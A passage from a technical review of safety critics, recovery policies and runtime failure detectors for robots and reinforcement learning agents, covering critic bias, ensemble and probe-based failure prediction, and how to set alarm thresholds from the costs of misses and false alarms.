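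Recovery RL outperformed the methods it was compared with on the ratio of successes to violations. Both are counted over all of training, with 1 added to each total to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio reflects violations during learning as well as the quality of the final policy. The researchers tuned every method to maximise this ratio.

On Object Extraction, performance fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy had no earlier data, and much less when they had that data but stopped learning during the task. The system performed well with only 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded transitions, which would include about 18 violations if they were as frequent as in the full set. That was enough for a simulated gripper with one typical way of failing, but a machine with many rare ways of failing would presumably need more.

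### Violations with and without an alarm

For each task, the table shows how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, and the warning distance that follows from the task's discount and threshold. It leaves out the two open spaces, where violations hardly ever happened. Where there are two values, the first is for the model-free version.

| Task | Violating states in earlier data | Warning of a certain violation | Violations with recovery already active |
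|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 2 steps | 83%, 86% |
| Object Extraction | 363 of 20,000 | 4, 6 steps | 95%, 98% |
| Object Extraction, moving arm | 896 of 20,000 | 6, 8 steps | 55%, 27% |
| Maze from images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 5 steps | 72%, 58% |
| Surgical robot, from images | 649 of 6,000 | 5 steps | 0% (model-free only) |

In Object Extraction, almost every violation came after an alarm, though Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that they count these violations as failures of the recovery policy even when the alarm was late. The model-based version did much better on this task, which they attribute to planning that compensates for errors in the critic. But they tuned the two versions separately, and the model-based one had two more steps of warning, so its advantage could come from better recovery, earlier alarms or both.

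In the surgical robot task, the only one of the seven that involved real hardware, every violation was a missed detection. The score never crossed the threshold, so even a perfect recovery policy could not have prevented the violations. The settings left little room for error, because the correct score five steps before a certain collision is 0.0503 and the threshold was 0.05. Using the alarm to call a human supervisor, as proposed, wouldn't have helped either.

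The share of violations that follow an alarm can't be used to rank critics, because it also depends on the recovery policy. Suppose a critic raises an alarm in 90 of 100 dangerous episodes. If the recovery policy saves 60 of the 90, then 30 of the 40 violations, or 75 per cent, follow an alarm. If it saves 85, only 5 of 15 do, or 33 per cent. The share falls even though the critic is the same, because the 10 episodes it missed make up more of the remaining violations. This may be why the share was lower for the model-based version in the task with the moving arm. A cleaner test would restart each failed run from the first alarm, using the best controller available.

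### Too few violations to learn from

An agent needs examples of safety violations to learn to predict them, but each violation it causes is one the safety system should have prevented. Luo and colleagues describe this as the central difficulty and get examples from other environments instead. They collect data from machines with different dynamics, such as legged robots with different weakened joints, and train the critic so that it needs only a few adjustments to fit a new machine. The dataset from the new machine can then be 10 to 100 times smaller than the earlier ones. In simulation, the method cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods.

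A simpler remedy is to discard safe transitions until violations make up a reasonable share of the data. This can inflate the risk scores when outcomes are partly random. If an action causes a crash once in 100 tries and the designer keeps one in five of the safe outcomes, the data will show about one crash in 21. The designer then has to raise the threshold to compensate.

### Scores that are too low

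When a policy picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, that estimate tends to be too low, even if the critic's errors average to zero. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's estimate for each is independently 0.1 too high or too low, with equal probability. The lower estimate will be 0.2 three times out of four, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 0.25. A recovery policy chooses actions this way, and the Bellman equation then carries the low estimate back to earlier states.

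Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, tested the cost estimates in two standard methods that limit average cost. They compared each critic's estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. An agent keeps trying an action with a high reward and an underestimated cost because the action seems better than it is.

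The correction stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to any state that resembles them. It adjusts this extra cost according to how far the critic's estimates have differed from the costs the agent actually incurred. The average error shrank to nearly zero, and violations fell in simulated navigation and running tasks. Adding the same fixed cost everywhere worked less well, and a constant of 5 produced more violations than a constant of 3, so both where the correction applies and how large it is matter. These critics estimate total cost and guide training, and the study did not use them to trigger a backup policy. However, the bias comes from choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates, which a recovery policy also does.

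Thananjeyan and colleagues use a simpler precaution, training two critics and taking the higher score. In the example with two actions, this would raise the average estimate from 0.25 to about 0.31 if the two critics made independent errors. Critics that learn from the same data will share some errors, which taking the higher score does not correct.

### Scores that are high everywhere

A discount close to 1 extends the warning distance, but it also adds up small risks from the distant future. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the critic at several discounts and found that at the highest discount, the predicted danger spreads across the map until safe and unsafe states are hard to tell apart.

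Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent chance of a violation at every step, in every state. The equation becomes Q = γ(0.01 + 0.99Q), which gives a score of 0.04 with γ = 0.8 and 0.50 with γ = 0.99. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore never raise an alarm with the lower discount factor and would always raise one with the higher, although the policy and its surroundings are the same. A critic for an agent that still makes mistakes can therefore use only a moderate discount factor, which limits how early it can warn.

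*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the discount with a fixed horizon. Its critic predicts the probability of remaining safe for the next H steps, so a threshold on its output applies directly to a probability over a known period. The designer still has to choose H, and training gives less weight to violations near the end of the period because they are harder to predict.

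Another way to recover the information lost through discounting is to predict the full distribution of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) predicts the distribution of total cost so that it can limit the average of the worst cases. Applied to violations, the same method could distinguish a certain crash five steps away from a 41 per cent chance of a crash at the next step, both of which an ordinary critic scores at 0.33.

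### Overestimating on purpose

If underestimating danger is worse than overestimating it, a designer can push the scores up. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions already in the data. The two effects largely cancel for familiar actions. An action that the policy is likely to choose but that is rare in the data ends up with a higher score than the evidence alone would give it.

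The agent samples up to 100 actions and takes one whose score is below the threshold, or the lowest-scoring one if none is. The threshold ε changes during training according to the formula ε = (1 − γ)(χ − F), where χ is the permitted rate of failures per episode and F is the rate in the previous round. If γ is 0.99, χ is 0.03 and there were no failures in the previous round, ε is 0.0003. When failures exceed the permitted rate, ε becomes negative, and the agent normally has to take the lowest-scoring action it sampled. In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods.

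A stricter limit made the agent learn its task more slowly and didn't eliminate failures. Even with χ at zero there were quite a few, because the critic's estimates were wrong at the beginning of training. Failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Overestimation protects against a critic's uncertainty about whether an action is safe, but an untrained critic can't identify which actions need caution.

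High predicted costs everywhere also give a policy little guidance on which way to move. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to be conservative only where needed. It estimates the critic's uncertainty about each recorded action from how much training on that action would change the network. The method raises the predicted cost more when this uncertainty is higher, and doubles the increase if the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain actions, it also fills in a cost from similar actions whose costs the critic predicts with confidence.

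Two simulated tasks in which a car must press buttons among hazards show the trade. The cost limit was 5 in both.

| Method | CarButton1: reward | CarButton1: cost | CarButton2: reward | CarButton2: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 | 9.50 | 7.51 | 10.30 |
| Ordinary critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 2.48 | 4.04 |
| Conservative critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.45 | 6.49 |
| Uncertainty-weighted critic | 6.38 | 6.01 | 7.69 | 6.32 |

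The uncertainty-weighted critic earned the most reward in both tasks, at a cost close to that of the conservative critic. Bethell and colleagues report a cut of roughly 40 per cent in violations, measured against the agent with no critic. The costs varied by 2 or more around these averages, so the small differences between critics mean little. Only the ordinary critic in CarButton2 stayed within the limit.

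Bethell and colleagues also compared each critic's map of costs with the true one, in a task where the car drives to a goal. The error in the map's slope was 0.10 for their uncertainty-weighted critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 1.95 for the conservative one. An accurate slope is important for a recovery policy that follows it to safety. A trigger only compares a score with a threshold, so the contrast between safe and unsafe places matters more. The conservative critic had the smallest error in this contrast, 0.04 against 0.08 for the uncertainty-weighted one, though the ranges overlapped. A system could reasonably use one critic to trigger the intervention and another to guide the recovery.

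Many methods estimate uncertainty by training several critics and measuring how much they disagree. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* compared its own method with one of this kind, which also approached zero failures but took longer to do so. *BCPPO* (2026) uses disagreement to make training more cautious, but warns that disagreement may reflect a lack of data or unstable training and doesn't prove that an action is unsafe.

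### Checking during the action

A correct score can go out of date before the machine finishes the action. In many robots, the task policy chooses a movement and a faster controller breaks it into small motor commands. If the critic checks only the whole movement, it won't detect a slip or a push halfway through until the next decision.

*Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) runs the critic in the fast control loop. In its navigation task, the policy chooses a move of up to 3 units, and the controller carries it out in pieces of 0.2 units, with random noise added to each. The critic scores each piece before the controller executes it. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system abandons the rest of the move and the recovery policy takes over. The baseline uses the same kind of critic and recovery policy but checks only once per decision.

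| Task | Training episodes | Checked once per decision | Checked at every small motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 120 | 12.5 successes, 2.1 violations | 61.8 successes, 1.1 violations |
| Maze by touch | 500 | 10.5 successes, 271.1 violations | 81.6 successes, 165.6 violations |

In navigation, violations fell by only one, while successes rose fivefold. Episodes ended at a success, a violation or a time limit, so about 105 of the competing method's 120 episodes must have run out of time. Frequent checks mainly allowed the agent to finish in time. In the maze, a robot arm had to feel its way along a channel with turns and loose balls, and pressing with more than 30 newtons counted as a violation. Even with frequent checks, a third of the training episodes ended in a violation.

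Moving the critic to the fast loop required different training data. A critic trained on large moves at first judged small ones poorly, and learning suffered badly until Zhang and colleagues added many small moves to the earlier data. They also had to lower the discount for navigation from 0.80 to 0.65. At the shared threshold of 0.3, this shortens the warning of a violation that is certain to happen from five steps to two, though the steps vary in length because the training data mix whole moves with fragments.

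The best of the 12 trained maze policies succeeded in 196 of 200 simulated runs, with two violations. Zhang and colleagues trained it further in simulation, then transferred it to a physical arm without adjustment. It completed all ten runs without a violation, including some with added obstacles and some in which a person pushed the arm with a stick. With only ten runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as one in four, at 95 per cent confidence.

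## How can an agent recognise trouble it has no examples of?

A safety critic learns from recorded violations, so its scores are informative only for situations similar to the recorded ones. But a neural network returns a number for any input. Suppose a classifier has learned that blocks topple once they tilt past about 15 degrees, and computes its risk score as 1/(1 + e^(15 − θ)), where θ is the tilt in degrees. The gripper then pushes an upright wine glass towards the edge of the table. The score is below one in a million because it depends only on tilt, which is zero, and doesn't account for the risk of the glass falling off the edge.

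Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, measured how well SAFE-MLP, a detector trained on recorded successes and failures, works on new tasks. On a physical robot arm working with cubes, its balanced accuracy was 99.2 per cent on the tasks it had trained on and 79.7 per cent on new ones. In a set of kitchen tasks, it was more accurate on new tasks (87.8 per cent) than on those it had trained on (78.4 per cent), so accuracy on familiar tasks is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

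An agent can instead learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when a run departs from it. This requires few or no recorded failures, but the departure may be harmless.

### Lack of data and randomness

Like the planner of Vlastelica and colleagues, a monitor for unfamiliar situations has to distinguish a lack of data from randomness. A single model's output may not show which applies, but comparing the outputs of two models trained on the same data can.

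Suppose human demonstrators steered a robot left around a familiar obstacle half the time and right the other half. Two copies of a policy trained on these demonstrations each give left a 50 per cent chance at that obstacle. At an unfamiliar obstacle, one copy gives left a 100 per cent chance and the other gives right a 100 per cent chance. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the options, and it is 1 bit for an even split between two.

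| Obstacle | Chance of left, by copy | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average entropy of each copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

The averaged prediction is the same in both rows, and at the unfamiliar obstacle either copy on its own would look perfectly certain. The difference in the last column measures the lack of data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) bases its risk score on this difference.

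### Unfamiliar and dangerous

A piece of fruit in the background of a camera image may be new to a policy without affecting how the robot picks up a bowl. Conversely, a robot in *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) sometimes spilled coffee beans by chance while pouring them into a bowl, although its movements resembled those in the training data. If it had been pouring boiling water, the same movement could have scalded someone.

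*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reports results in which unfamiliarity and failure were only loosely related. The researchers altered the sizes or positions of objects in three simulated tasks. The policies still succeeded in 29 to 57 per cent of the altered runs, and they failed in 11 to 60 per cent of the unaltered ones. These rates and the number of runs imply that a perfect novelty detector, one that flagged every altered run and no others, would have predicted failure with a balanced accuracy of between 56 and 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

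### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same job with some random difference between them. Their outputs end up similar where training data are plentiful but can differ elsewhere. The 2026 study by Römer and colleagues applies this idea to large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Training several policies from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers trained two copies of one pre-trained policy further, on the same data in different random orders.

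These policies generate movements by flow matching. The policy starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps, following a velocity that the network computes at each step, until they form a short sequence of movements. The monitor follows one copy's path and computes both copies' velocities at each point along it, then does the same for the other copy's path. The risk score, called velocity-field disagreement, is the average of

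[s / (1 − s)] · |v₁ − v₂|²

where s runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (finished movements), and v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities. With ten steps, the weight is 0 at the first, 1 halfway and 9 at the last, so late disagreement counts most. The weight comes from a proof that, for exact velocities, the integral of this quantity equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

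The tests covered two simulated benchmarks and three tasks on a real arm: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking bowls, and closing a brick in a drawer. Thresholds came from 10 or 20 successful runs per task. The score's balanced accuracy averaged 72 per cent, 8 points above the best competing method. It raised false alarms in 19 per cent of successful runs, compared with 42 and 46 per cent for two novelty detectors trained on the same data. Together these figures imply that it detected only about 63 per cent of failures.

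Running a second copy also takes time. On the real arm, two copies took 1.53 times as long per decision and gave 73 per cent accuracy, while four copies took 2.48 times as long and gave 78 per cent. Adding random noise to one policy's weights, instead of training a second copy, gave 68 per cent at 1.17 times the original duration. An ensemble made this way misses errors that both copies inherited from the original policy, because those errors produce no disagreement.

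### FIPER: two scores that must agree

FIPER, the system in the 2025 study, needs only one policy and no recorded failures. Its observation score uses random network distillation, in which a second network is trained to reproduce the output of a small network with fixed random weights. The training uses only observations from successful runs, so a large gap between the two outputs suggests that an observation is unfamiliar. Both networks take the policy's encoding of the camera image as input, which leaves out much of the detail that doesn't matter to the task.

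The action score measures the uncertainty in the policy's choice of action. A generative policy can produce many candidate movements for one observation, and FIPER samples between 30 and 256 of them. For each future moment, it divides space into cells, counts the candidates in each, and computes the entropy. The distance between candidates would be a misleading measure of this uncertainty. If half of them pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and half 10 cm to the right, in two tight clusters, their standard deviation is 10 cm but the entropy is only 1 bit. When the policy has no clear plan and its candidates are spread evenly over eight cells of 1 cm, the standard deviation falls to 2.3 cm while the entropy rises to 3 bits.

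FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps, because policies often recover from a single odd image. It raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Suppose each score alone would raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of successful runs and miss 10 per cent of failures. If their errors were independent, requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds would cut false alarms to 4 per cent and raise missed failures to 19 per cent. Requiring only one would give 36 per cent false alarms and 1 per cent missed failures. Real scores are correlated, so the changes are smaller.

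Römer and colleagues tested both rules with several kinds of threshold, including a constant one and one that varies with the time since the start of the run.

| Threshold | Scores required | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies with time | Both | 91% | 35% |
| Varies with time | Either | 100% | 95% |
| Constant | Both | 59% | 13% |
| Constant | Either | 93% | 57% |

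The main results use the first row. Its threshold has no guaranteed limit on false alarms, while the constant one does as long as conditions match those in calibration. By task, the results were:

| Task | Test runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of a correct alarm (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 400 | 75% | 43% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 800 | 84% | 38% | 28% |
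| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 300 | 98% | 56% | 32% |
| Folding a rope into a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 30% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair under a table (real) | 20 | 100% | 7% | 27% |

Average balanced accuracy was 78 per cent, against 69 per cent for the best earlier method. The action score alone reached 74 per cent. Requiring both scores helps only where they are wrong in different cases. With the chair, it cut false alarms from 40 per cent to 7 per cent. In some tasks the observation score added almost nothing. With the T-shaped block, the action score alone caught 99 per cent of failures with 57 per cent false alarms, practically the same as the full system.

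These figures are probably optimistic for a new task, because the researchers chose each method's window and threshold type using results from the same five tasks. The action score also did worse in the 2026 ensemble study, where its balanced accuracy averaged 61 per cent with other policies and mostly other tasks.

### Accepting either signal

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule, raising an alarm if either of two scores is high. One is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the policy's internal features are from their training average, scaled by how much they usually vary. A deviation of 4 units therefore counts as large if the usual spread is 1, but not if it is 10.

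The other score measures how much the policy changes its plans. A robot might plan 16 movements, carry out 8 and then plan again, so the unused half of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. The score is the average gap between the overlapping parts, divided by the robot's speed. It is smoothed over time because an occasional change of plan is normal. Together, the two scores add only 1 to 3 milliseconds per decision, whereas FIPER's action score requires many samples.

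The distance score did better when a robot repeated an action endlessly, and the consistency score did better when it moved jerkily. Combining them made the detector reliable across more tasks, but the combination did not always beat the better score alone. For one policy in a long kitchen task, detection quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.99 with consistency alone, 0.62 with distance alone and 0.74 with both. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that both scores can miss a policy that stops confidently or ignores its instruction.

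Distance scores have particular trouble with new tasks, because every observation may be unfamiliar whether or not the policy can do the task. In simulated tests by Park and colleagues, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0 per cent balanced accuracy on familiar tasks to 51.3 per cent on new ones, about the same as guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar drop for FIPER's observation score. Its AUROC, the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, fell from 0.87 to 0.66, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. FIPER's action score rose slightly in the same test, from 0.79 to 0.84. *SAFECAST* (2026) also describes detectors that warn late or not at all when the lighting or wording changes.

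### Failure signals inside the policy

The numbers a policy's network computes while choosing an action may contain signs of failure before the robot moves. SAFE trains a small classifier, or probe, on these numbers. However, it labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, so if a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it beside the bowl, the good grasp also counts as an example of failure.

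Park and colleagues train a detector to find the bad moments in a run using only the run's outcome. Their first training rule requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. The second finds the sharpest rise within a failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On new simulated tasks, the detector's balanced accuracy was 83.4 per cent for the OpenVLA policy and 89.2 for π0, compared with 77.5 and 80.1 for SAFE-MLP. Labelling all moments alike, while keeping the rest of the training the same, lowered accuracy by about 19 points. The method still needs failed runs from some tasks, so the results show only that failure signals carry over from one task to another.

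Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, tested whether detectors flag failures at the right moment. They marked where the robot first clearly departed from its task, and where it recovered if it did, in 500 simulated runs for each of three policies. Their detector first trains on rough labels computed from the size of the planned movements and how much they change from one plan to the next. It then trains on human labels for the 15 per cent of available runs it is least certain about. The table gives the AUROC for individual moments in new tasks, as a percentage, using the better of two versions of the detector.

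| Policy | Rough labels only | Full method | Best rival | Common way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 42.0 | 90.5 | 76.6 | Repeating a failed grasp |
| π0-FAST | 76.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 | Swinging widely |
| OpenVLA | 64.8 | 66.5 | 67.7 | Standing still |

For π0, the rough labels alone did worse than guessing, probably because π0 typically fails by repeating the same grasp, which keeps its plans very consistent. The same pattern can therefore indicate trouble in one policy and normal operation in another, but a few human labels were enough to correct the error. OpenVLA plans one movement at a time, so it has no overlapping plans to compare, and the method had no advantage on new tasks with this policy.

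At its most accurate setting, FailureSpot's average alarm came slightly before the average marked onset. A few very early alarms could produce that result, so it doesn't show how many alarms came in time. All these probes score the policy's present state. *ReAP* adds a network that predicts the detector's features after the proposed action, and scores those predicted features as well.

### Stalled progress

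A robot can also fail by making no progress, even when every image and movement looks normal. Bhardwaj and colleagues detect this with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the policy's internal numbers, trained on successful runs to estimate the fraction of the task that remains. The risk score is this estimate minus the fraction that should remain at that time. If successful runs average 100 steps, 40 per cent should remain at step 60. If the probe estimates 70 per cent, the score is 0.3, and the robot is about 30 steps behind.

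In simulation the probe's AUROC for whole runs was 0.91, and 0.90 on tasks left out of its training. But it caught failures late, because a run takes time to fall behind. With false alarms held to 5 per cent, it had caught no failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19 per cent by halfway and 64 per cent by the end. On a real arm, its AUROC for individual moments was 0.87 at stacking blocks but only 0.26 at pouring coffee beans. A version trained on other tasks scored 0.84 at pouring, and so large a difference suggests that 20 test runs per task are too few to rank methods.

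Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, use stalled progress to trigger interventions while a robot is learning. A network trained on successful and failed runs estimates a value V, which rises towards 1 as the task nears completion. A low value at one moment is a poor trigger, because V often dips when the robot makes contact, lines up a part or adjusts its grip. The system therefore adds up how far recent progress has fallen short:

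R = (1 − V) · Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVᵢ)

Here ΔVᵢ is the change in value i steps ago, ε is the expected gain per step, and γ gives older steps less weight. With ε at 0.02, a ten-step window and no γ weighting, a robot stuck at V = 0.4 has a shortfall of 0.2, so R is 0.12. If V dips during contact but still gains 0.2 over the ten steps, the shortfall is zero. After an alarm, the system finds a similar past situation in its memory and steers the robot towards a better state that followed it.

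The researchers trained a UR7e arm on five real tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, with a person ready to take over.

| Trigger used during training | Success afterwards | Share of training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement only | 81% | 34.3% |
| Predicted failure | 77% | 24.6% |
| Sustained stagnation (UniIntervene) | 88% | 14.6% |

The reduction in human control is the more reliable result, because it appeared in all five tasks. Success rates were measured over only 20 test runs per task, so chance could produce a difference of 7 percentage points. When Deng and colleagues removed the trend over time from the trigger in two tasks, success fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The table counts only human interventions, so it doesn't show how many of the system's own interventions were unnecessary.

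### Task failure and harm

Nearly all these results concern task failure. In the FIPER tests, a run with the T-shaped block failed if the block covered less than 90 per cent of its target when time ran out. Ma and colleagues label a moment as a failure when the robot no longer makes meaningful progress. Deng and colleagues target runs that are "not unsafe yet fail to progress". A robot that stands still for a minute has failed by any of these definitions, even though standing still may have been the safest action.

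The opposite case, where the robot completes its task but causes harm, is worse for a safety monitor. A robot can put the bowl on the plate and hit someone's hand on the way, and a detector trained on task outcomes would count that run as a success. The problem is more serious for detectors calibrated on successful runs. If the robot swung a knife close to a person in every calibration run and always completed the task, the resulting threshold would classify that movement as normal.

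How much task failure and harm overlap depends on the job. Römer and colleagues contrast surgical assistance, where an early warning may justify more false alarms, with logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless and someone has to spend time checking each alarm. The overlap also depends on how success is defined. Several of the tasks set by Bhardwaj and colleagues require the robot not to spill anything or push another object off a plate, so some kinds of damage count as failure there. Applying the same detectors to safety would mean labelling runs by the harm they caused or nearly caused, and leaving the near misses out of the calibration data.

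## Where should the threshold lie, given the costs of the two errors?

An early warning may justify more false alarms in surgery than in a warehouse because the consequences of missed hazards and false alarms differ between the two settings. If a designer can quantify how bad each error is, and the risk score is a probability, a short calculation gives the threshold.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the monitor does nothing. An intervention costs c, whether or not it is needed. The harm costs H in the same units, and the backup policy prevents a fraction e of it.

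Doing nothing costs pH on average. Intervening costs c plus the harm that the backup fails to prevent, (1 − e)pH. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p > c/(eH)

Suppose stopping a robot costs 5, an injury costs 1,000 and the backup prevents 80 per cent of injuries. The robot should stop when p, the probability of injury if it carries on, is above 5/800 = 0.00625, or one in 160. At p = 0.01, carrying on costs 10 on average and stopping costs 7. At p = 0.005, the costs are 5 and 6, so the robot should carry on.

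| Share of harm the backup prevents | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.00625 |
| 50% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.5 |
| 0.5% or less | Never intervene |

The value of e can change from one moment to the next. When the backup policy is weak, the threshold should be higher, because the intervention costs the same but does less good. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a filter for racing cars that accounts for tyre grip, since a car on a slippery track can recover from fewer states. The threshold rule compares acting now with not acting at all, so it leaves out the gain or loss from waiting.

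The cost of intervening must also include any harm the intervention causes. Winder and Kuchar's simulated pilots sometimes flew into a collision while avoiding a false threat. The threshold in the example rises to about 0.0075 if one unnecessary stop in 1,000 causes an injury, and to about 0.0185 if one in 100 does.

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives a threshold that looks different, F/(M + F), where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. It assigns no cost to a correct alarm. The two formulas agree if M is the extra cost of a miss over a correct alarm. In the robot example, a miss costs 1,000 and a correct alarm costs 5 + 200 = 205, so M is 795 and the threshold is again 5/(795 + 5) = 5/800. Elkan (2001) gives the general form, with a separate value for each combination of prediction and outcome, and *Decision from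 Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) restates it.

### Detections against false alarms

Motro and colleagues simulated pairs of cars meeting at a left turn, starting most of them close to a collision. They estimated the probability of a crash by sampling 20,000 possible futures for each run. Sampling this many is too slow for a real car, but it shows what a nearly perfect estimate would achieve. They set the cost of a false alarm to 1 throughout.

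| Cost of a miss | Threshold | Looking 1 s ahead: crashes missed, false alarms | Looking 2.5 s ahead: crashes missed, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 56.1%, 2.8% | 87.0%, 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 13.5%, 7.0% | 22.1%, 17.4% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.8%, 19.2% | 1.8%, 56.1% |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of crashes detected against the share of harmless runs with an alarm. Changing the threshold moves the monitor along its curve. Only better information raises the curve, and looking further ahead lowers it. To detect 98.2 per cent of crashes, the alarm had to go off in 19.2 per cent of harmless runs when looking one second ahead and in 56.1 per cent when looking 2.5 seconds ahead.

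The curve gets flatter as the threshold falls. At one second, the first cut in the threshold gained 43 percentage points of detection for 4 points of false alarms, while the second gained 12 for 12. The best place to stop depends on the costs and on how common danger is. Detection theory expresses this with the likelihood ratio L, which is how many times more probable the monitor's observation is when danger is present than when it isn't. If π is the share of moments that are dangerous, the cost rule becomes

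L > [(1 − π)/π] · [c/(eH − c)]

With the robot's costs, if 1 moment in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor should raise an alarm only when L exceeds 63. If 1 moment in 100 is dangerous, L only has to exceed 0.62, so the monitor should raise an alarm even when the evidence slightly favours safety.

On a curve built from likelihood ratios, L is also the slope at the chosen threshold. A slope of 63 is possible only where the false-alarm rate is below 1/63, or 1.6 per cent, because the detection rate can't exceed 100 per cent. The AUROC is a poor guide to choosing a monitor for rare danger because it averages over the whole curve, including the parts that are irrelevant to that robot. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) reports 0.792 for a driving-risk score, but readers can't tell from that figure alone how many dangers the score would catch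 at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

### When danger is rare

Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of dangerous steps but also raises false alarms in 1 per cent of safe ones. In a million steps, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900. Only about 1 in 100 alarms would be real.

Whether such a monitor is useful depends on the costs. With the robot's figures, acting on every alarm costs 10,098 × 5 = 50,490 and prevents 99 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 79,200 worth of harm, so it is worthwhile even though 99 in 100 alarms are false. If each stop cost 10 instead of 5, the interventions would cost 100,980, more than the harm they prevent.

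A monitor may also not be worth using even when most of its alarms are correct. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured costs in units of one reset of the robot, and set the length of a typical successful run at a tenth of a reset. In one group of simulated runs, 13.7 per cent failed. A stalled-movement monitor caught 88 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 7.25 per cent of the successful runs, so about two in three of its alarms were correct.

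Correct alarms, however, came at step 133 on average, in runs that would have timed out at step 220. Each one therefore saved only 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset, and the robot had to reset either way. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets because it stopped a run that would have succeeded. The monitor therefore needed about 14 correct alarms to offset each false one, and it would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01 per cent.

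The designers had aimed for a rate of 5 per cent. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose thresholds to minimise lost time, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. Another monitor reduced lost time in three of six tests with weaker policies, most of all where 34 per cent of runs failed. These results concern only lost time. A monitor that prevents injuries would have a far larger H, which could justify many more false alarms.

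### Fixing one error rate instead

In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced an approach in which the designer sets a limit on how often one kind of error may occur and then makes the other as rare as possible, without assigning a numerical weight to harm. They proved that, for two fully specified alternatives, a threshold on the likelihood ratio does this best. Both approaches therefore use the same curve and differ in how they choose a point on it.

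Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues (2014), in *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers*, applied this idea to a system that warns drivers to brake. They allowed the system to miss 1 per cent of the cases where a driver would react too late, and minimised false alarms within that limit. With reaction times from the whole population, the system had to warn any driver with less than 3.3 seconds to react. For a driver who averaged 1.3 seconds and varied little, 1.8 seconds was enough. In calculations based on assumed reaction times, using individual times reduced false alarms from over 60 per cent of warnings to 29.5 per cent. Because these percentages are shares of warnings, they aren't comparable with the rates on a detection curve.

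Fixing an error rate suits cases where people can't agree on H, or where a regulator sets the limit. The drawback is that the choice ignores the other error, however much harm it does. In the left-turn simulations, a limit of 1.8 per cent on missed crashes leads to nearly three times as many false alarms at 2.5 seconds as at one second. The limit also implies a relative weight for the two errors, since a designer who chose 1.8 per cent there would set the same threshold as one who judged a missed crash 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

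*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a way to limit both error rates by leaving some cases undecided. The drawback is a larger number of undecided cases, and in one constructed example almost every case is left undecided, however much data is available. A moving robot has to do something in the meantime, so its designer would still have to choose whether an undecided case should stop the robot, let it continue or call a person.

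### A score that works as a probability

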